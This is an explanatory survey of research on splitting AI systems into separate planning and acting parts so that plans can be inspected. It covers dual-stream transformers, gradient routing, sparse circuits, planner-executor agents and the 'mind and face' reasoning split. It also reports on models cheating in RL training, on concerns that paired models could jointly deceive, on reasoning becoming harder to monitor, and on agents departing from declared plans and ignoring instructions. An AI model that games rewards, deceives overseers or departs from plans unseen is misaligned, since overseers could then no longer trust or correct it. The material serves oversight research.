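A recurrent transformer with a single state did about as well as HRM on Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku test, so they don't credit the hierarchy with HRM's accuracy. They argue that the hierarchy is valuable because it gives researchers two states they can alter separately. In a network with one state, a swap replaces both the draft and the working. HRM's split made it possible to discover that swapping in another z_H overwrites a Sudoku, while swapping in another z_L ruins a maze.

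This is useful for research but less useful for monitoring the model. The split gives an observer two states to inspect, but it doesn't establish what either contains, and that can differ between tasks. Someone who had learned from Sudoku to watch z_H would not see the route through a maze until shortly before the model output it. They would have to repeat the swapping experiments for every new task before relying on either state.

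It is also uncertain whether the task itself determines the roles. The Sudoku and maze results come from one trained model each, and a second maze model might divide the work differently. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) instead tests five separately trained copies of a recurrent transformer that uses the same weights for both levels, running them on 1,000 Sudokus while restricting which cells they can attend to. The results suggest that the choice of cells matters, but the Sudoku comparison narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Repeating the swaps on several HRMs trained for the same task would show whether the roles are stable enough for an inspector to rely on.

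## Splitting a language model's internal state by function

HRM has two states with separate updates and names, but in the trained networks the states' roles differed between Sudoku and mazes. Other researchers have tried to enforce a division inside a language model by reserving part of its internal vector or some of its weights for one kind of computation. Some wanted to make transformers easier to interpret in general, while others wanted to remove unwanted knowledge or behavior. None of their models has a planner, but anyone designing a model with one needs to know what drawbacks an enforced split has and whether it survives training.

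### Separate streams for attention and feed-forward blocks

In March 2026, Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream, which attention and feed-forward blocks normally share, into a sum of two streams:

x = x_t + x_e

The token stream, x_t, starts as the embeddings of the input tokens, and only attention adds to it. The context stream, x_e, starts at zero, and only the feed-forward blocks add to it:

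x_t ← x_t + Attention(x, x_t)

x_e ← x_e + FeedForward(x)

The feed-forward blocks read both streams. Attention uses both to decide which positions to look at, but copies content only from the token stream.

The split could make it harder for a model to plan a word in advance, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit", though Kerce and Fox don't discuss this. Attention never copies the context stream, so whatever a feed-forward block computes at one position stays there. It can influence later positions only by changing where the attention heads look. A dual-stream model would have no direct way to pass the planned word to later positions.

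Kerce and Fox also restricted how attention heads share information. Each head has its own block of numbers within the vector, and they compared three main ways of mixing the blocks:

- *Dense.* One matrix mixes all the numbers from all the heads, as in an ordinary transformer.
- *Kronecker.* A head can receive multiples of other heads' blocks, but nothing can change or rearrange the numbers within a block. If x_h is the block of head h, the result for head k is y_k = Σ_h W_kh · x_h. With six heads, W has only 36 entries.
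- *Independent.* Each head has its own matrix and receives nothing from the others.

They trained models with about 29 million parameters on grade-school teaching materials. The table shows the loss on held-out text.

| Mixing in attention | Mixing in feed-forward blocks | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
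| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The increase of about 8% in loss is larger than it sounds, because it raises perplexity from about 11 to about 14. The model becomes as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens instead of about 11. Kerce and Fox recommend the Kronecker version, which increases loss much less.

The 2.5% figure leaves out any harm from using two streams, because the dense baseline in this table also has two. In a separate comparison, a two-stream model had a loss of 2.67, about 3% higher than the 2.58 of an otherwise similar single-stream model. The recommended design is therefore probably about 6% worse than an ordinary transformer. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons used different vocabularies and lengths of training.

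### What the two streams hold

Some parts of the model became easier to inspect. The Kronecker weights form a small table of how strongly each head's output feeds into every other head's. Individual heads also seemed to specialize more. In the version with independent attention, one head attended most strongly to the word a pronoun referred to in 48.3% of cases, compared with about 25% to 30% for heads in the dense version.

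The evidence that the two streams have different functions is weaker. Zeroing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, and zeroing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. Kerce and Fox take this as confirmation of the split, but the token stream contains the input words, so removing it would damage the model whatever else the stream did. They also say that random word embeddings in the token stream do more damage than zeros, although their figures show less damage (28%).

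Further doubt comes from a variant of the design in which the token stream keeps the original embeddings throughout and everything the network computes goes into the context stream. Its loss was 2.66, almost the same as when attention had a stream to itself. Kerce and Fox prefer this variant because it keeps the input words unmixed. But it gives up the separation between what attention writes and what the feed-forward blocks write, which was the main idea of the design.

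They make two further claims without testing them directly. When they sharpened attention so that each head attended almost entirely to one token, the loss rose by only 16% to 27%, which they take as a sign that the models had learned discrete algorithms. The dense version's loss rose by a similar amount (20%), so the restrictions on mixing can't explain this robustness. They also suggest that heads in the Kronecker version correct one another's errors through the weights in the table, but they didn't change any of those weights to check. They acknowledge that they have not traced which heads carry out which operations.

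### Sending a topic to chosen weights

Gradient routing leaves the architecture alone and controls which weights learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, apply a mask during backpropagation, the step of training that works out how each weight should change. If a is the output of a layer and m is a mask of ones and zeros, the layer passes on

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

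where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the training signal. The sum always equals a, so the model's predictions don't change. Only the weights that produce the unmasked parts of a learn from that piece of data.

In one experiment, they trained a model with 303 million parameters and masked the training signal wherever the next word was "California", so that in 13 of the 20 layers it passed through only the first number in the residual stream. That number came to represent California, and increasing it made the model write about the state. This is an unusually simple case of an internal state that people can both read and use to steer the output. But the number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had masked the signal only for "California", so it represented more than the word they chose.

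Cloud and colleagues call this spread "absorption". Once the chosen weights can handle the labelled examples, they also help with similar unlabelled ones, which reduces the training pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. The method can therefore work even when some relevant examples are unlabelled.

In a larger test, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. When they deleted those neurons, the loss rose by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons were clearly used for much more than virology. After brief retraining on web text and on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on biology texts but only 0.032 above it on web text, so the virology knowledge had been mostly in the deleted neurons.

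Later versions separated topics more cleanly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, also trained on some ordinary text with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They used this method to confine biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Reaching the same loss on general topics took about 5% to 6% more computation.

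They measured how much knowledge still ended up in the wrong weights by training a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the topic to confine. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled tokens. This share fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, although all of these models are very small.

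Gradient routing can also confine a behavior. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) routed examples of cheating to removable neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons almost eliminated the cheating, including kinds that their detector couldn't recognize.

### Labels for planning

To place planning in one region, a designer would have to identify which training data involves planning. A classifier can label a Wikipedia article as biology, but planning isn't tied to a topic, and almost any passage may require some. Cloud and colleagues describe choosing data for broad capabilities as an open problem.

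Planning sentences in a chain of thought are an obvious candidate for routing because a language model can label them fairly easily. But routing "I'll solve this by applying the area formula" would train the chosen weights to write such sentences. The computation that selected the formula may have happened earlier, at unlabeled tokens.

A designer could instead label positions in the text where the next word depends on a later one, such as "an" before "accountant" or the line break in a couplet. Absorption might then draw other kinds of planning into the same region. That is a lot to expect, since absorption in the California experiment spread only to closely related places, and planning a rhyme may have little in common with planning a proof.

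Another option is to sort the training signal by its source, as Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn did. A mask could then restrict the pre-caching signal, which comes from later tokens, to training a reserved part of the vector. This would need no labels, but the reserved part would collect plans along with anything else useful for later tokens, such as a character's name or the language of the passage. Wu, Morris and Levine found that features useful for the next token often help with later ones, so the signals from the next token and from later tokens may train largely the same features. None of the routing experiments above tested this approach.

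### Sparse weights with no assigned roles

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI let training determine what each part of the network does, but limited the number of nonzero weights to try to make the result easier to trace. They trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

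They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end in a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held the rest of the model at its average value. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

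The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new error is much better evidence that they understood the circuit than a tidy diagram of it would be.

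Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They expect circuits for complex behavior in more capable models to be extremely large. A plan for a paragraph would presumably involve far more than 12 nodes.

The circuits may also differ from what the full model does. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) largely reproduced the reduction in circuit size on simple English tasks, but also found a circuit for a nonsense task, producing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit had about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". Some nodes also had different meanings in the circuit than in the full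 model.

In another task, the correct pronoun matched the first of two names. Drori ran the search only on sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, many circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun, while the full model was right 81% of the time. These results are evidence against the search method rather than against sparse training. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero, and says that using their average values might have given more faithful circuits.

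Evidence that doesn't depend on this search still favors sparse models, though more modestly. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters. The rules held up reliably on new text for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't fully explain what the weight does.

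### Assigning, steering and finding a function

Training can't change a function assigned by design if the code rules out the alternatives. In the standard dual-stream model, for example, attention can never write to the context stream. But such a rule can only constrain parts of the architecture, not what a vector means. A designer could reserve a stream for one module's output and call it the plan, but training could still fill it with a draft answer, as seems to have happened with HRM's high-level state on Sudoku.

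Gradient routing uses examples to define the function, so it can target meaning directly. However, how well it separates that function from the rest of the model depends on the labels and the training. An inspector would know where to look for the plan, but would still have to work out what the vectors there represent and check that nothing important had formed elsewhere.

Sparse training avoids the risk of mislabeling a part in advance. Ordinary transformers already divide some work by depth without being designed to, so a sparse model might well form a planning circuit that researchers could trace. But they would have to find it after training, and Drori's nonsense task shows that such a search can produce a convincing circuit even when there is nothing to find.

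Gradient routing looks like the most practical basis for a planner in terms of computation and scale. It added about 5% to 6% to the computation in the Wikipedia model, and it is the only one of the three approaches that researchers have tested on models with billions of parameters. The dual-stream model's extra loss can't be directly compared with that percentage, because Kerce and Fox didn't measure how much more training would make up for it. But even perfect routing would give only the loose form of the split, because it only limits which weights learn from an example. Every later layer can still use the whole prompt when the model runs.

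## Separate models for planning and for acting

When one model plans and a separate model acts, they share no residual stream, so the plan has to pass between them as a message. If the message is text or code, people can read it without a probe or a trained decoder. Some developers already split AI agents (language models that take actions such as clicking links or editing files) in this way. Their main aim is usually better performance, but there is also a safety argument for the split.

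### Plans that another system has to understand

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) contrasts a single agent that plans and acts on its own goals with an "open agency", in which different systems do different parts of a job. In an open agency, people prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models propose plans. Independent systems compare and evaluate the proposals to help select one. Task-specific agents then carry out the selected plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget.

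His everyday example is travel planning. One model might propose three itineraries and another might check them against the traveler's budget. The traveler then picks an itinerary, and a booking agent makes only the reservations listed in it.

A single agent's plan may exist only in its activations. In an open agency, the plan has to be in a form that another system can act on, so Drexler expects that people will often be able to read it too. Evaluators can also reject a plan that is poorly explained. The roles are separate, but one very capable model could fill all of them. Drexler thinks the design suits long projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, better than tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving a car.

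One commenter on the post argued that a written plan isn't enough, because an inspector would also have to examine the planner's activations to check that the plan isn't deceptive. For example, an itinerary can be complete and accurate without revealing why the planner chose a particular airline.

The other objection is about how little a choice between plans conveys. Even if evaluators could read four billion proposals, picking one would give the system only

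log₂(4,000,000,000) ≈ 32 bits

of information about what they want, while a single kilobyte of plan holds 8,000 bits. Almost everything in the chosen plan would still come from the planner. The commenter suggests asking for feedback on pairs of proposals over many rounds, which would convey much more.

Drexler's narrower claim holds despite both objections, because people who can read a plan before anyone acts on it have a chance to stop it. But they would have to trust the planner about anything the written plan leaves out. His post makes an argument without experiments, so it can't show how well agents work when a separate model plans for them.

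### Training a planner and an executor

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses separate planner and executor models to carry out tasks on websites. Both are copies of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned separately. For the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify the top contributor and follow them. The executor receives the plan and the current page's HTML, and outputs an action, such as clicking a link.

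The planner needed examples of requests paired with good plans, which didn't exist. A language model can't simply invent them, because it doesn't know how each website works. Erdogan and colleagues created the data in three stages:

1. *Collecting actions.* GPT-4o wrote new requests similar to those in an existing training set. A web agent attempted them, and another model kept the runs that it judged successful. This added 923 runs to the 1,113 existing examples.
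2. *Working backward to plans.* A language model read the actions in each successful run and wrote a plan that fitted them, noting which actions belonged to each step.
3. *Adding more plans.* GPT-4o wrote 10,000 more pairs of requests and plans modeled on the earlier ones, then another 5,000 resembling tasks that the system had failed.

The plans from the second stage describe actions that had already worked, so an executor should be able to carry out their steps. There is less evidence that the 15,000 plans from the third stage can be carried out, because no agent tried them on a website.

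In the fuller version, the planner also writes a new plan after every action, using what is now on the page. For example, once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the planner can name the person to follow. The table shows the percentage of 165 tasks that the system completed on WebArena-Lite, a set of simulated websites. Each row from the fourth onward adds to the one above it.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
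|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85 | 36.97 |
| Untrained | 14.21 | 23.63 |
| Trained on the existing examples | 22.42 | 20.60 |
| + plans from new runs | 24.24 | 30.30 |
| + 10,000 written plans | 27.10 | 39.40 |
| + 5,000 targeted plans | 29.63 | 43.63 |
| + a new plan after every action | 44.24 | 53.94 |
| + written reasoning in both models | – | 57.58 |

With a trained executor, the best fixed plans raised success by 6.7 percentage points, or about 11 tasks, compared with having no planner. An untrained planner lowered it by more than 13 points. Erdogan and colleagues suggest that its plans didn't fit the websites and confused the executor. These comparisons are slightly unfair because the executor in the top row was trained without plans.

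The rows below it are better evidence that the executor uses the plan. The executor's success rate rose from 23.63% to 43.63% as the planner improved, though its own training data stayed the same. This doesn't establish that it carried out each plan. To test that, someone would have to give it a plan for a different goal, such as following the second-highest contributor, and check whom it followed.

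Replanning after every action gave the largest single gain for both executors, but it makes the plans less useful to an inspector. A successful run took eight actions on average, so an inspector would have about eight plans to read, and a change of plan might appear only one action before it took effect. The team notes that replanning this often is also slow, and suggests letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

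The same method, with a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 81.36% on WebVoyager, a test on real websites. This was the best result at the time for a text-only system, so separate planning can work well on practical tasks. But the executor reads each web page directly, so this is the loose form of the split, and text on a page could influence its actions without appearing in a plan.

### What a planner loses by working alone

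A planner that doesn't see every action and error message has less to read, but it may miss something useful. In the ICLR workshop paper *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, Sompalle (2026) compared three ways of organizing GPT-4o. In one, a single agent planned, acted and kept its own memory. In another, a planner and an executor shared a memory. In the third, the planner, executor and memory were all separate, and the agent consulted the memory only when needed.

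All three designs completed every task. With few distractors, the single agent scored higher than the fully separate design on all five measures of quality. It did much better at giving tools the right inputs (8.08 against 7.12 out of 10) but only slightly better at planning (4.77 against 4.63). Sompalle suggests that the single agent used the raw record of its own actions as a kind of chain of thought. The version with shared memory did not score highest on any measure.

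As the number of distractors rose from 6 to 25, the single agent's running time grew from 71 to 231 seconds, while the fully separate design's grew from 189 to 260. The separate design was still slower at the highest load tested, although Sompalle concludes from its slower growth that separation is better under heavy load. The study used one model and only 15 tasks per configuration, so small differences in quality may be due to chance. The results still suggest that separate roles, while easier to inspect, may come with somewhat less careful work.

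### A program as the executor

Leakage through the executor disappears if the executor is an ordinary program that receives only the plan. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought* (Lyu et al., 2023) takes this approach. A language model translates the question into code, and a solver runs the code to compute the answer.

Suppose a museum charges adults $12 and children half price, and the question is how much two adults and three children pay. The model might write

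adult = 12

child = adult / 2

total = 2 × adult + 3 × child

and the solver would return 42. Anyone can run these lines and get the same result. Changing the 3 to a 4 has to change the answer to 48, so the plan is causally used by construction. The solver never sees the question, and H(y | z) = 0, so the code fully accounts for the answer.

The code doesn't show why the model wrote it. If the second line were "child = adult", the answer would be 60. A reader could see where the mistake was, but not whether the model had overlooked the discount or misunderstood who it applied to. The model could also have worked out the sum internally and written only "total = 42". The solver would return the right answer and the code would still fully explain how it got there, but the reasoning would have stayed inside the model.

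In the notation of the general form, the solver makes p(y | z) completely transparent, while p(z | x) is still a language model. Classical planning software makes part of the planning transparent too. A language model can describe a situation in a formal language that lists what each action requires and changes, and a search algorithm then finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. People can check why the algorithm chose those actions given the description, but they still have to trust the description.

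Both methods need a task that someone can state formally, such as calculating a museum bill. A rule such as "don't harm anyone" is hard to put into code. Web navigation also requires an executor that can interpret unfamiliar pages, so Plan-and-Act uses a language model for this.

### One model to reason and another to answer

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, has proposed a different division for models that reason in text before answering. One model would write the chain of thought, and a second would read it and write the answer that users see. In an ordinary reasoning model, the same weights produce both, so training based only on the answer can also make the reasoning less informative. With two models, developers could train the second on how it presents answers without changing the reasoning model.

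Researchers tested this split in 2025 under the name "mind and face", using models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in three settings. They combined it with a second change, which stopped training from rewarding the reasoning for making the answer look more acceptable. The combination preserved readable reasoning better than ordinary training in all three settings. The models performed about as well or better in two settings, but their score fell almost to zero in the third. Using only one of the changes in that setting lowered the score less but also preserved less of the reasoning. The split therefore helps, but these results don't support relying on it alone.

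Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, thinks the idea is a good experiment but doubts it makes sense as a safety method for models in use. The reasoning stays informative only if developers don't train on it. If it shows that the system is misleading people, developers can't use that evidence to train the problem away, so they would have to discard the model. Demski expects companies would more often make excuses for what they had seen. He also worries that the two models together could still form a deceptive system, even if the reasoning model writes honestly about what it is doing.

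Supporters reply that readable reasoning is meant to show developers when their other methods have failed, so that they can try something else, rather than to make a model trustworthy. They also hope to use a fairly weak model to write the answers, since it would be less able to plan a deception. Demski accepts that a lie detector that works only some of the time is better than none. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what companies would do if they learned that their methods had failed, which experiments on small models can't settle. The issue also affects current systems, since OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model's written reasoning has become harder to monitor.

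### How closely executors follow plans

Splitting a system into a planner and an executor doesn't stop either model from planning internally, as a single model can. The planner's output may depend on reasoning that isn't in the written plan. If the executor is a language model, it may interpret an instruction differently from the planner, or ignore it because of habits learned in training.

Coding agents provide good evidence of such habits. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 attempts by four language models to fix software bugs. The standard plan came from the agent's written instructions, not from a planner model, and had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check the patch. They scored each attempt by

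compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear, and order is the share that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity is below 1 if the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code and patches it but skips both kinds of testing gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity. Its overall score is 0.63, which is high for an agent that skipped half the plan.

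Devstral-small followed the plan's phases in order but added work of its own, while GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 almost never did anything outside the plan but often omitted phases or changed their order. Without a plan, the agents followed workflows from their training, which overlapped with the standard plan to varying degrees, so every executor in the study already had something like a plan before it received one.

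Agents still fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without one, and reminding them of it every five steps improved both compliance and success. They did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Removing a phase from the plan also lowered success, even for agents that had usually skipped that phase. A plan can evidently affect an agent's work in ways that someone reading the plan wouldn't predict, so influence on the result is not enough to meet the standard for causal use.

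In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), each model wrote a plan for a task, then received that plan as text and chose its actions one at a time. A run counted as following the plan only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, though it could take other actions in between. The table gives the range across three models.

| Test | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
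|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (tasks in a simulated home) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 6–21% |
| WebArena (simulated websites) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 18–52% |

Some of the decline with length is expected, because each added step is another chance to depart from the plan. An agent with an 85% chance of keeping to each step would complete a five-step plan as written 44% of the time and a ten-step plan 20% of the time. The drop on ALFWorld is steeper, but few of the plans there were that long.

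The figures are also uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the automatic checker's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other slightly more, at 0.35. Someone who can read a plan easily may still be unable to tell whether the agent followed it.

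On ALFWorld, a language model's grades of plan quality had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded (the correlation was never above 0.18). This may partly reflect how little the grades varied, since most types of plan averaged above 2.4 out of 3. Even so, Drexler's evaluators may do little to improve the outcome by approving the plans that look best.

An agent that meets an unexpected error should change course, so low compliance with a plan isn't always a fault. It would be safer, though, for the agent to stop and request a new plan, so that the written plan still matches what it does. Agents also don't always follow ordinary instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined the standing instructions that programmers leave for coding agents and found an average compliance of 59.8%. Agents tended to follow a given instruction either always or never, which suggests that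 repeated testing could identify the ones they ignore.

Oota and colleagues also used a program to pass the executor one part of the plan at a time, in order. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld, success rose from 48% to 56% with a single fixed plan, and to as much as 92% in a version that tried several plans and kept the best result. For Qwen3.6-35B, the fixed plan made almost no difference (55% against 54%). The program guarantees that the executor receives the steps in order, but what each step means in practice still depends on the executor. It can carry out "identify the top contributor" by counting code changes, counting comments or clicking the first name on the page.
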